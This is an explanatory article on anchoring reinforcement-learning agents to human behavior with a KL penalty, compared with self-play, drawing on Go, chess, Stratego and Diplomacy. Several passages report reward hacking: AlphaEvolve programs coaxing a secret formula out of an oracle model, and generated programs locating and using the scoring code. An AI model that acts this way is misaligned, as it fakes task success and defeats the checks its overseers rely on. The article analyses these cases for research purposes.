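# Anchoring AI agents to human behavior: what it prevents and what it costs

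## What it means to anchor an agent to human behavior

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent takes actions and receives a number called the reward, and training makes actions that earned high rewards more likely. The agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Anchoring keeps this policy close to a second, fixed policy, called the anchor, while the agent trains or plans. The anchor is usually a model of what people do in the same situations.

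Anchoring matters because optimizing hard for reward tends to lead an agent to unusual actions. If people already took the best-scoring action all the time, there would be little to gain from training past human behavior. Some unusual actions are discoveries, which do the task better than anyone had managed. Others are exploits, which earn high reward through a flaw rather than by doing the task well. Because the training reward is only a proxy for what the designers want, a discovery and an exploit can earn the same reward.

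### Discoveries and exploits from the same search

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, ran AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. In AlphaEvolve, a language model rewrites programs, and the system builds on the ones that score best. It is not a reinforcement-learning agent, but it is under the same kind of pressure toward a high score. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it slightly improved on the best known solution in 23 of the problems and matched it in 36. One of its finds was a solid for a three-dimensional version of the moving-sofa problem, which asks for the largest object that can get around the corners of a corridor. The solid's volume is at least 1.81, and the researchers believe that it beats the two earlier candidates.

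They also set AlphaEvolve a guessing game. Its programs earned 1,000 units for each hidden mathematical function they identified, and they could spend 10 units to put a simple question to an "oracle", a cheap language model that knew the function and had instructions never to reveal it. At first the programs asked sensible questions, such as whether the function was periodic. Then the search found phrasings that led the oracle to write out the formula while answering. From then on, the best programs were the ones that extracted the formula fastest. The researchers had to restrict the oracle to "yes" and "no".

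That exploit worked through a leak in the environment. In other cases the scoring rule is wrong, and the agent does something legal that nobody wanted. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacking, the usual name for this behavior, into these two types, but describes the boundary as fuzzy because the reward and the environment define the task together. The distinction helps in deciding whether to change the reward or fix a bug, but it doesn't help much in telling an exploit from a discovery when the only evidence is a high score.

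*Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) describes an experiment in which Gemini 3.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote scheduling algorithms for a cloud-computing task. Some of the programs searched the running code for the scoring functions, then used them to test candidates and keep the best. Genuine algorithms scored at most about 0.01, while the hacked ones typically scored above 0.015. After reading programs by hand, the researchers discarded everything above 0.015. That was reasonable for this task, but the filter would also have discarded a real breakthrough with a score that high.

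### Copying people, ignoring people, and the objective in between

Behavioral cloning, the simplest way to model human behavior, trains a network to predict what people did in recorded situations and then uses the predictions as a policy. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu et al., 2021) describes Maia, a set of chess models built by other researchers, each trained on roughly 10 million online games. In 53% of cases, the strongest Maia model picks the same move as a player rated about 1900. The paper's own Go network, trained on about 73,000 professional games, matches professionals' moves 58% of the time.

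Copying people limits how well an agent can play, though. The weakest Maia models seem to play a little better than the people they copy, probably because averaging over many players removes individual blunders. The strongest Maia model plays worse than the people it copies in all but the fastest games, and Go programs built on imitation alone had reached only mid-expert level on public servers, despite learning from the best players' games. Predicting a strong player's typical move is evidently easier than reproducing the planning behind it.

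In self-play, by contrast, the agent trains against or alongside copies of itself and learns only from the reward, so nothing in its training favors an action because people take it. The famous example is DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed the best human Go players without training on human games.

Anchoring sits between the two. The agent maximizes

expected reward − λ × KL(policy, anchor)

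where λ (lambda) is a number that sets the anchor strength. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. To compute KL(policy, anchor), take each action's probability under the policy, divide it by the anchor's probability, take the logarithm, and average the results, weighting each action by how often the policy takes it. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. A huge λ gives back the anchor, which is to say behavioral cloning. At zero the anchor is gone.

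For a single decision this objective has an exact solution:

policy probability ∝ anchor probability × exp(reward / λ)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so each action's probability is its right-hand side divided by the total over all actions, which makes the probabilities sum to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the derivation. At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one action to another can't improve the objective, so every action must have the same marginal value. This value is the reward minus λ × (log(policy / anchor) + 1). Setting it equal to a constant and solving for the policy gives the formula.

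*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) proves that this solution is the only one and notes that many fields arrived at it separately. Physicists know it as the Boltzmann distribution, control theorists published versions in 2005 and 2007, and people who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it. The paper's identity also shows that maximizing the anchored objective is the same as imitating a particular target, the human model with each action's probability scaled up or down by its reward. An anchored agent is therefore still an imitator in a sense, and λ sets how much the reward distorts what it imitates.

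### A worked example

Suppose an agent faces one decision with three possible actions. People nearly always take the ordinary action, so the anchor gives it probability 0.998. It earns reward 1. The other two actions, a discovery and an exploit, each have anchor probability 0.001 and proxy reward 3, but the discovery's true value is 3 and the exploit's is 0.

At λ = 1, the ordinary action gets weight 0.998 × e, or about 2.71, and each rare action gets 0.001 × e³, or about 0.02, so each rare action has about 0.7% of the probability. At λ = 0.2, the exponents are five times larger, and each rare action gets about 49%, leaving about 2% for the ordinary one.

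| λ | Ordinary action | Discovery | Exploit | Average proxy reward | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 98.5% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| 0.5 | 90.1% | 4.9% | 4.9% | 1.20 | 1.05 |
| 0.3 | 38.8% | 30.6% | 30.6% | 2.22 | 1.31 |
| 0.2 | 2.2% | 48.9% | 48.9% | 2.96 | 1.49 |

The discovery and exploit columns are the same in every row because the formula distinguishes actions only by their anchor probability and proxy reward, and these two actions have the same values for both. No choice of λ can make one more likely than the other. The anchor can separate them only if people are less likely to take one than the other. If the exploit had an anchor probability of 0.00001, it would be a hundred times less likely than the discovery at every λ.

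The change is also abrupt. The penalty for moving entirely to an action with anchor probability 0.001 is λ times about 6.9 nats (the natural logarithm of 1,000). The extra reward is 2, so the move becomes worthwhile when λ falls below 2 / 6.9, or about 0.29. Because the penalty grows only with the logarithm of an action's rarity, rarity protects less than it might seem to. For an action that people take one time in a billion, the threshold is about 0.097, so cutting λ to a third is enough to offset a millionfold difference in how often people take the action.

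The last column rises as λ falls because the example has one exploit for each discovery, so the rise isn't an argument for loosening the anchor. With two exploits per discovery, the average true value is exactly 1 at every λ, and optimization doesn't improve it. With ten, the true value at λ = 0.2 is about 0.28, while the proxy is 2.99. The example also assumes that exploits are merely worthless, and harmful ones would make these figures worse. The ratio of exploits to discoveries depends on the task and its reward, and the objective has no term for it.

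The effect of λ depends on the scale of the rewards (multiplying both by ten leaves the policy unchanged), so λ values can't be compared across experiments that scale rewards differently. Most tasks take many steps, and *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that the solution keeps the same form at each step, with an action's long-run value, including later penalties, replacing its immediate reward.

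The penalty adds up over a plan. A plan of ten moves, each of which people would make one time in ten, gets a total penalty of about 23 nats, while a single move that people make one time in a thousand gets 6.9. So a long, mildly original plan can be penalized more than one very strange action. That seems backwards if discoveries tend to take many moves and exploits few, though nothing guarantees that they do.

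### The two directions of KL

The penalty depends on the order of the arguments to KL. KL(policy, anchor) averages over what the agent does, so it heavily penalizes actions that people almost never take. KL(anchor, policy) averages over what people do, so it penalizes the agent for abandoning common human actions but leaves it more room to add new ones.

If the anchor gives a rare action probability 0.001 and an ordinary action 0.999, and the agent chooses each half the time, KL(policy, anchor) is about 2.8 nats and KL(anchor, policy) is about 0.7. If the anchor instead gives the rare action a probability of one in a million, KL(policy, anchor) rises to 6.2, while KL(anchor, policy) stays at 0.7 because the agent still takes the ordinary action half the time. If people split evenly between two actions and the agent gives one of them probability 0.001, KL(policy, anchor) is about 0.7 and KL(anchor,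 policy) is about 2.8.

The literature is inconsistent about which order of KL is "reverse," so writing out the arguments is clearer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training language models with human ratings, describes "reverse" KL as the kind that penalizes a model only where it places probability. For a penalty toward an anchor, that is KL(policy, anchor). Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, use "reversed" for the opposite order, KL(anchor, policy).

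Grill and colleagues also solve for the policy under the KL(anchor, policy) penalty. Each action's probability is λ × anchor probability / (α − reward), where α is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the worked example, each rare action gets about 25% at λ = 1, compared with 0.7% under KL(policy, anchor). At λ = 0.2 each gets about 45%, close to the 49% under KL(policy, anchor). This penalty preserves human habits better, though. At λ = 0.1 the ordinary action keeps about 5% of the probability, compared with roughly one in a million under KL(policy, anchor). The discovery and the exploit still get equal probability, because this formula also distinguishes actions only by their anchor probability and proxy reward.

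KL(policy, anchor) is the standard choice for language models. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) explains that the penalty is meant to keep the model from drifting into nonsensical text during training. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compares the two directions of KL on only one small model and one kind of task, mathematical reasoning, and finds that KL(policy, anchor) works better. It suggests this is likely because the other direction keeps the model's output more varied than is useful for mathematics.

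The KL(anchor, policy) form appears in AlphaZero, which was not designed with an anchor. AlphaZero chooses a move by simulating many continuations, guided by a network's initial guess about which moves are good. Grill and colleagues show that the share of simulations each move receives approximates the solution of the KL(anchor, policy) objective, with the network's guess as the anchor. The anchor's strength is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of simulations, so a hundred times more search weakens it about tenfold. AlphaZero's anchor isn't human, because the network learns from self-play. Jacob and colleagues made the same search human-anchored in chess and Go by using a network trained on human games instead. For the board game Diplomacy, they built a separate method, piKL, on KL(policy, anchor), and they remark that the exact form of the penalty mattered less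 to them than using a reasonable one.

### Where human data can enter

A penalty is only one route by which human behavior gets into an agent. There are at least five.

- Starting weights. Designers train the network by behavioral cloning, then switch to reinforcement learning. Nothing holds the policy in place after the switch. Jacob and colleagues tested two earlier Diplomacy agents trained by self-play, and the one that began from a human-trained network predicted 37.8% of human orders against 29.1% for the one that began from scratch. That is a trace of the human start, but they judged both to be poor models of people.
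- A lasting penalty, as in the anchored objective. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, combined this with human starting weights, and its designers' stated reasons were to aid exploration and to preserve a variety of strategies.
- The search. A human-trained network can steer the simulations, and it can also decide which moves the search considers at all. In Diplomacy, Jacob and colleagues' agents weighed up to 30 of the actions that an imitation policy rated likeliest on each turn. This is a harder limit than any penalty, because a move that misses the list has no chance, however good it is. A second network, trained on the results of human games, estimated how good each outcome was.
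- Starting positions. Training episodes can begin from situations that occurred in recorded human play or human driving. The agent remains free to act as it likes from there, but it gets its practice in the situations that people actually reach.
- A model of partners. The agent trains with or against simulated people, usually products of behavioral cloning. Its own policy carries no penalty; what changes is which actions earn reward, since a signal that only a copy of the agent would understand now earns nothing.

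These routes are independent, so setting λ to zero closes only one of them. An agent with no penalty may still have started from weights trained on human data, or may search only among moves proposed by a network trained on human data. An agent learns from scratch only if all the routes are closed.

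## The case for learning without human data

Some researchers would use no human data at all. They argue that human data speeds up early training but limits how good the agent can eventually become. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017), the DeepMind paper that introduced AlphaGo Zero, concluded that learning from reward alone took just a few more hours than learning from expert games and reached a much higher level of play.

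Copying people caps a network's skill because its target, the play in its records, is fixed. An agent that plays against itself always faces an opponent of its own strength, so each improvement gives it a better opponent to learn from.

### An early precedent in backgammon

The idea is about 25 years older than AlphaGo Zero. Gerald Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, first built Neurogammon, a backgammon program that learned from experts' moves. His next program, TD-Gammon, learned from games against itself, using a method called temporal-difference learning. Its network estimated each side's chance of winning from a position. After every move, training shifted the estimate for the previous position a little toward the estimate for the new one, and at the end of the game toward the actual result. Over many games, the results affected the estimates for earlier and earlier positions, back to the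 first moves.

By 1994 Tesauro was reporting that TD-Gammon played at master level. The program also led tournament players to replace the standard move for a few opening rolls with the one it favored.

TD-Gammon is imperfect evidence for learning without human data, because its strongest versions used features that Tesauro had designed by hand. Silver and colleagues list similar help in other early self-play programs, some of which started from weights trained on human examples or practiced against existing programs. Backgammon's dice probably helped TD-Gammon too, since they lead to varied positions even when both players have narrow habits.

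### How AlphaGo Zero learned

Self-play took longer to succeed in Go. Two earlier programs that learned this way, NeuroGo and RLGO, reached only a weak amateur level. The first AlphaGo programs began from human games. One network learned to predict expert moves and then improved by reinforcement learning, while a second learned to predict the winner. AlphaGo Zero instead has a single network that starts with random weights.

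1. The network looks at a position and proposes moves. It gives a probability to each of 362 options (the board's 361 points and a pass) and a value between −1 and +1 for how likely the player to move is to win.
2. Tree search improves on the proposal. It simulates 1,600 continuations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. At each point in a simulation it follows the move with the highest Q + U, where Q is the average value found so far beyond that move and U is a bonus for moves it has rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the result updates Q for every move on the path.
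3. The program plays. The share of simulations that went through each move becomes that move's search probability, and the program picks its move accordingly, for both sides, until the game ends and the rules determine a winner.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its proposals look more like the search probabilities and its values more like the actual results. The improved network then guides the next round of searches.

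The bonus in step 2 is

U = c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this move)

where P is the network's probability for the move and c is a constant. Suppose that c is 1 and that the search has run 100 simulations. The network's favorite move, with P = 0.6, has had 60 of them and an average value of 0.10. A move the network thought unlikely, with P = 0.1, has had 10 and an average value of 0.30. The favorite scores 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 and the unlikely move 0.30 + 0.09 = 0.39, so the next simulation goes to the unlikely move. If it keeps doing well and ends with 1,200 of the 1,600 visits, its search probability is 75%, and step 4 pushes the network's 10% toward that figure.

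The quantity that training reduces is

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here z is the game's result (+1 or −1), v the network's value, π the search probabilities and p the network's probabilities. The first term shrinks as the network gets better at predicting winners, and the second as its proposals approach what the search found.

Grill and colleagues' result about AlphaZero's search also applies here. The search behaves like an agent anchored to the network's first guess, but each pass through step 4 shifts that anchor toward the moves the search favored. The next search starts from the new anchor, so the program isn't permanently tied to any style of play, as it would be if the anchor were a fixed model of human moves.

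Two details keep self-play from reinforcing the network's own errors. A quarter of the starting probability in each search comes from random noise, so the search still explores some moves that the network rates poorly. A new version of the network generates training games only after it has won more than 55% of 400 games against the current best version.

Learning Go from scratch still involved some built-in knowledge. Silver and colleagues report building in the exact rules, a scoring procedure, a network structured to fit the board's grid, and the fact that rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the game. They supplied no example games or advice about good moves. They didn't even forbid a player from filling in its own eyes, a self-destructive move that all earlier programs had ruled out.

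### What the Go results show about human data

AlphaGo Zero's first training run lasted three days and 4.9 million games. After 36 hours the program was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0, under the two-hour time limits used in Lee Sedol's match. A second run, with a network twice as deep, lasted 40 days and 29 million games. The resulting program won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

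The ratings below come from a tournament with five seconds per move. On the Elo scale, a 200-point lead means the stronger player wins about three games in four.

| Program | Elo rating | Human games in training | Handcrafted features | Hardware in play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 | Yes | Yes | 176 graphics processors |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | Yes | Yes | 48 of Google's AI chips |
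| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | Yes, at the start | Yes | 4 of Google's AI chips |
| AlphaGo Zero | 5,185 | No | No | 4 of Google's AI chips |

The 100–0 score doesn't isolate the effect of human data, because the two programs differ in many other ways. In a separate test, Silver and colleagues trained four network designs on the same set of self-play games. Replacing AlphaGo Lee's type of layers with AlphaGo Zero's added over 600 Elo points, and merging the two networks into one added about 600 more. Together, these design changes added roughly 1,200 points, compared with a total gap of 1,446 between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero in the table.

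AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison. It has the same network design, learning algorithm and search algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but its training started from human games. It is rated 1,119 points above AlphaGo Lee, which is more than three quarters of the gap between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero. The remaining 327 points can't be attributed to the human games alone, because Master also kept AlphaGo Lee's handcrafted features and its rollouts, which are fast simulated games for judging a position.

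The best-controlled experiment isolates copying. The researchers trained a network of AlphaGo Zero's own design on games from KGS, an online Go server, and compared the resulting player with the self-taught one. The human-trained player was much stronger at first. Its network also predicted professionals' moves better, choosing the same move in 54.3% of positions against 49.0% for the self-taught network. Yet the self-taught player was beating it within the first 24 hours of training. (The researchers write that the human-trained network was better at predicting who won professional games as well, but their own table lists a smaller error for the self-taught network, 0.177 against 0.207.)

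So copying human games alone leads to a lower maximum strength in Go than self-play, even with AlphaGo Zero's network design. Some of that gap may reflect the skill of the players copied, since the KGS records were amateur games. The experiment does not show whether starting from human games lowers final strength when the self-play that follows is unconstrained. Master is the only evidence on that question, and it is confounded.

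AlphaGo Zero had never seen a human game, yet it agreed with professionals on 49.0% of moves, which suggests that much of professional play is what any strong player would find. In the second, longer run, agreement rose to 51.3% even as its lead over them grew, so its advantage came from the moves where they differed.

### What it found, and in what order

Professional Go players have standard corner sequences, called joseki. Silver and colleagues counted how often such sequences appeared in AlphaGo Zero's training games and found that it had discovered five common professional joseki on its own, including the small avalanche and the knight's move pincer. Ten hours into training, it favored a weak corner move. At 47 hours, its most frequent choice was an invasion at the 3-3 point, which professionals also play. It later dropped that line for a previously unknown variation.

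The program's style of play also changed. After three hours of training, it captured stones greedily, as beginners do. By 19 hours, it showed a grasp of influence and territory. A game from the 70th hour had several battles and ended in a half-point win.

The self-taught Go program learned ladders surprisingly late. A ladder is a chase in which one player keeps threatening to capture a group of stones and the other keeps escaping by one step, in a zigzag that can cross the whole board. Human beginners learn ladders in their first lessons, because a teacher can explain them in a minute. The outcome may depend on a single stone on the far side of the board, dozens of moves away, which is a plausible reason ladders are hard to learn from wins and losses. Human data would clearly have shortened the early part of training.

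Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote in *AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind's announcement of the result, that the method was stronger because it was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge." The new corner variations fit that description. But AlphaGo Lee, which had trained on human games, had already startled professionals with move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol, so a program can find new moves without starting from scratch.

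### Chess, shogi and Stratego

*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) describes AlphaZero, which applied nearly the same loop to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. Chess was a harder test of the claim than Go because the best chess programs were already far better than any person. Stockfish, then among the strongest, judged positions with rules that people had written and tuned over years. It also examined about a thousand times as many positions per second as AlphaZero. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, and once trained it won 155 games of a 1,000-game match, lost 6 and drew the rest. In shogi, it won about 91% of its games against the champion program Elmo.

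Those four hours reflect the hardware as much as the learning, since 5,000 specialized chips were generating games in parallel. AlphaGo Zero's three days also depended on parallel play. At 0.4 seconds a move and perhaps 200 moves a game, its 4.9 million games would take about twelve years to play one after another. Human data looks dispensable when an agent can get this much practice in so little time.

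Communications of the ACM reported that a later program in the series learned without even being given the rules. It built its own model of how moves change the game, but the environment still enforced the real rules and provided the result.

Unlike Go and chess, the board wargame Stratego hides the identity of each side's pieces from the other, so players have to bluff and guess. DeepMind's 2022 Stratego program (Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues, *Mastering the game of Stratego with model-free multiagent reinforcement learning*) reached expert level with no human games. Its training also penalized straying from an anchor, but the anchor came from self-play rather than human behavior. Whenever training settled on a policy, that policy became the new anchor. The penalty was meant to stop self-play from cycling through the same strategies.

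In *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (2025), Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues describe their agent as vastly superhuman. They put its training cost at a few thousand dollars, whereas earlier attempts cost millions and fell short of the best human players. This weakens the argument that human data saves money, at least for games that a computer can simulate quickly.

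### The two essays

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, drew a general conclusion from cases like these in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argues that methods that keep improving with more computing power, chiefly search and learning, eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. Building in researchers' own understanding of a problem helps at first and is satisfying, he says, but progress then levels off and the added structure makes it harder to use more computation. He finds this pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, and advises researchers to build systems that can make discoveries themselves instead of building in what people have already discovered.

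Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* argues mainly against knowledge that people write into a system by hand, such as Stockfish's rules or AlphaGo Lee's features. A network trained on recorded games or text still learns and still improves with computation, so one can accept the essay's whole argument and still train on human data.

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues that imitation can reproduce many human abilities to a competent level but probably can't produce superhuman ones across many important fields. One reason, according to the essay, is that training in mathematics, coding and science has used or will soon use most of the data good enough to improve a strong agent. Another is that human data doesn't contain what people haven't yet discovered, such as theorems nobody has proved.

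Silver and Sutton argue that rewards based on human judgment also limit what an agent can learn. Developers often train language models on ratings from experts who judge an answer before seeing its results. An agent trained this way can't learn a strategy whose value the raters don't recognize. They instead want "grounded" rewards, which come from the consequences of an agent's actions, such as exam results for a tutoring agent or measured strength for an agent that designs materials. A person can also supply a grounded reward by reporting whether a cake tasted good, rather than judging the recipe in advance.

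"Welcome to the Era of Experience" uses a thought experiment to argue that an agent cannot move beyond human reasoning by learning only from it. An agent that had learned to reason from people 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one trained 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each of these by testing predictions against the world, which an agent that only absorbs human thought cannot do.

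This is a good argument against imitation alone, but Silver and Sutton's main recent example doesn't support starting without human data. AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning. Silver and Sutton also write that experience and human data aren't exact opposites, and that a small amount of human data may support a great deal of learning by experience.

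"Welcome to the Era of Experience" also discusses safety risks. Agents that act on their own for long periods give people fewer chances to step in, so they require "a high bar of trust." Moving away from human data and human ways of thinking may also make systems harder to interpret. The paper lists three possible safety benefits as well. An agent that keeps learning could notice that its behavior is causing distress and change it. People could correct a bad reward gradually, for example by revising the goal of a factory agent told to make paperclips before it consumed the Earth's resources. And learning that depends on physical trials, such as drug testing, can go only as fast as the trials.

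The case depends mostly on the second benefit, which is conditional. Exam results and heart rates are proxies, like the scores that AlphaEvolve's programs learned to collect by tricking an oracle. Correcting such proxies by trial and error works only if somebody notices the problem while it is still small and the agent hasn't learned to hide it. Silver and Sutton concede that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment."

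### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver left Google DeepMind and now runs Ineffable Intelligence, a company based on these ideas. In a WIRED interview relayed by Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária*, he compared human data to a fossil fuel that gave AI an incredible shortcut, and systems that learn for themselves to a renewable source. The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence* gives his aim as a superintelligence that "self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge." *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by two of his investors, Huang and Lin, describes a system that learns everything from its own experience, starting with basic motor skills, with no pre-training. Such a system would have fewer ways to take in human data than AlphaProof had.

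In April 2026 the London company raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*, calls this Europe's largest seed investment ever. Sovereign AI (2026), the British government's AI investment arm, invested alongside the British Business Bank and offers the companies it backs access to the country's largest AI supercomputers. In June the company chose Google Cloud as its preferred supplier of computing (PR Newswire, *Ineffable Intelligence Selects Google Cloud To Power Its Superintelligence Mission*, 2026).

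By September it had added six people with the title of cofounder. Kahn reports that three of them, Chris Apps, Wojciech Czarnecki and Junhyuk Oh, had worked with Silver on AlphaStar. AlphaStar started from human games and stayed anchored to them. These announcements cover money, machines and staff, but no trained system, so the plan is still a bet that the argument is right.

Sutton founded his own company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* outlines their "big world hypothesis" that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent must keep updating its approximations. This hypothesis fits poorly with the evidence from games, where the simulator was perfect.

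### What the games have in common

Silver and colleagues wrote that their method applies most directly to two-player zero-sum games with perfect information. Stratego has hidden information, but like the other games it has exact rules, an unambiguous reward, and two players with opposed interests.

Exact rules let a program generate millions of games and learn from each. In Go the reward is winning, which is what the designers want, so it avoids the trouble with proxies, and an odd move that wins is a discovery. Defining the reward still took some care, because under the usual human rules the score isn't well defined if play stops before the borders of territory are settled. The researchers therefore trained with a stricter scoring procedure. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that the older self-play systems never moved from such closed problems to open-ended ones, which have many goals, none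 of them exactly defined.

Self-play can offer a guarantee in two-player games where one side's win is the other's loss. Let u(A, B) be policy A's average result against policy B, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and let the players swap colors between games. Then u(A, B) = −u(B, A). If self-play arrives at a policy S that no policy beats, then u(B, S) ≤ 0 for every policy B, so u(S, B) ≥ 0. S therefore at least breaks even on average against any opponent, including people whose games it has never seen, without needing a model of how they play.

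The proof covers only the end point of self-play, not whether training reaches it. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that always switches to the best reply to its previous policy cycles through rock, paper and scissors forever, while the unbeatable policy plays each a third of the time. Some learning rules avoid this. If each player's average regret (how much better it would have done per game by always using the best single policy in hindsight) shrinks to zero, the average of the policies it used approaches an unbeatable one. Nobody has such a proof for a large network trained on Go. Each new version of AlphaGo Zero was tested only against the previous best, and strong self-taught Go programs can have blind spots that a weaker player can exploit.

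Flipping the sign fails when the players' interests aren't opposed. Suppose two drivers approach each other on a narrow road. Both score 1 if they each keep to their own left or each keep to their own right, and 0 otherwise. An agent that always keeps left scores perfectly against copies of itself, and so does one that always keeps right, but the two collide when they meet. More self-play wouldn't help, because both solutions earn the same reward. To choose between them, the agent needs to know which side people use.

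## The case for anchoring agents that must deal with people

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, reproduced the two-driver problem with learning agents. They used self-play to train 20 separate groups of ten agents on a grid of roads. Each agent earned 1 point for reaching a goal and lost 5 for hitting another agent. Agents did well within their own group, but some groups had learned to keep left and others to keep right, and an agent placed in a group with the other habit scored worse.

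Both habits are equilibria. An equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only its own. A convention is the equilibrium that a group happens to use when others would have worked too.

When players gain by cooperating, a game can have an enormous number of equilibria, and people use only a few of them. Self-play may reach any equilibrium, and its reward doesn't favor the ones people use. More computing power doesn't solve this problem, because it makes the agent better at whichever equilibrium it reaches. Between 2018 and 2022, Lerer, Peysakhovich and several colleagues at Facebook (now Meta), including Anton Bakhtin and Noam Brown, built a case for anchoring from this observation.

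Lerer and Peysakhovich's remedy needs only a little data about the group that the agent will join. They trained agents to maximize

reward + λ × Σ log(policy probability of the observed action)

The sum runs over a small set of recorded situations, each paired with what a member of the group did. It raises the agent's score for giving those actions high probability, so it works like a KL(anchor, policy) penalty. With 20 recorded actions, two for each driver, agents learned the correct side of the road. Behavioral cloning on the same 20 actions produced bad drivers. An agent can learn to drive from the reward, so it only needs the data to learn which side to use.

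In a second game, a speaker had to tell a listener which of three landmarks to go to, using any of 20 symbols. There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ways to give each landmark its own symbol, and a speaker and a listener from separate training runs couldn't communicate. Cloning was enough for the speaker, which had to learn only three symbols, but it failed badly for the listener, which also had to learn to move. Self-play with fairly few observations worked for the listener too.

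The third game was a Stag Hunt. Two agents could each collect plants worth 1 point, or catch a stag worth 5 points to both if they reached it at the same moment. Hunting alone earns nothing, and early in training the partner isn't hunting yet, so ordinary self-play settled on collecting plants in every run. With moderate amounts of data from agents that already hunted, training often reached the hunting equilibrium. These agents scored higher than pairs that trained together from the start, so in this game the data led to a better equilibrium as well as better compatibility with a partner.

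The partners in all three games were programs, so the experiments show the mechanism but not how people respond to it. The experiments also assume that the group already plays an equilibrium. If some of its habits are mistakes, records of them are a worse guide.

### Diplomacy without negotiation

Diplomacy is a board game about the European powers on the eve of the First World War. Each of the seven players begins with three or four units and the same number of supply centers, and a player wins by controlling 18 of the 34 centers. On each turn, everyone writes orders in secret and reveals them at the same time. A unit can hold, move, or support another unit, including a rival's. Only one player can win, but players rarely make much progress without help from others.

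In the usual game, players negotiate between turns. The "no-press" version forbids messages, so players can signal only through their orders. A common scoring rule for draws gives each player the square of their center count, divided by the sum of everyone's squares. Seven equally good players would each average 1/7, or 14.3%.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, built DORA, which learned the game with no human data. Its training loop resembles AlphaGo Zero's but uses a different search. A player can often choose among more than 10²⁰ combinations of orders, so one network proposes a short list of candidates for each player. Another network estimates how good the resulting positions are, and the search looks for an equilibrium among the candidates. To find moves that the first network overlooks, the program randomly changes the orders of a few neighboring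 units in good candidates, then adds the best new combination to the list if it beats the current equilibrium. Both networks then train toward the search's results.

DORA was superhuman in a popular two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria. Top players of that version could practice against it as much as they liked before playing 26 official games. DORA's average score was 87%, or 78% after a statistical correction for luck. However, an opponent that the researchers trained only to exploit DORA won about 90% of the time.

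In the seven-player game, the researchers put one copy of an agent among six copies of another. SearchBot, an earlier program, searches with networks trained on human games. HumanDNVI-NPU starts from such networks, improves by self-play, and takes its candidate moves during training from a fixed network trained on human games.

| One copy of | Among six copies of | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
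| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |
| HumanDNVI-NPU | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| HumanDNVI-NPU | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | HumanDNVI-NPU | 2.2% |

The most telling comparison is between the two DORA runs, which used the same method with different random seeds. Each does badly when the other is in the majority. It is more likely that each run learned its own conventions than that one is weaker, because a weaker run would lose whichever run was in the majority.

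For example, when two allies in Diplomacy want to take a province, one has to move in while the other supports that exact move. Either ally can take either role, but the attack fails if both move or both support. Both ways of assigning the roles can be stable, and an agent that has learned one will fail with allies who use the other.

DORA had some success against some human-like opponents. It scored 22.8% against six copies of DipNet, a fairly weak network that imitates human players, though SearchBot scored 49.4% against the same opponents.

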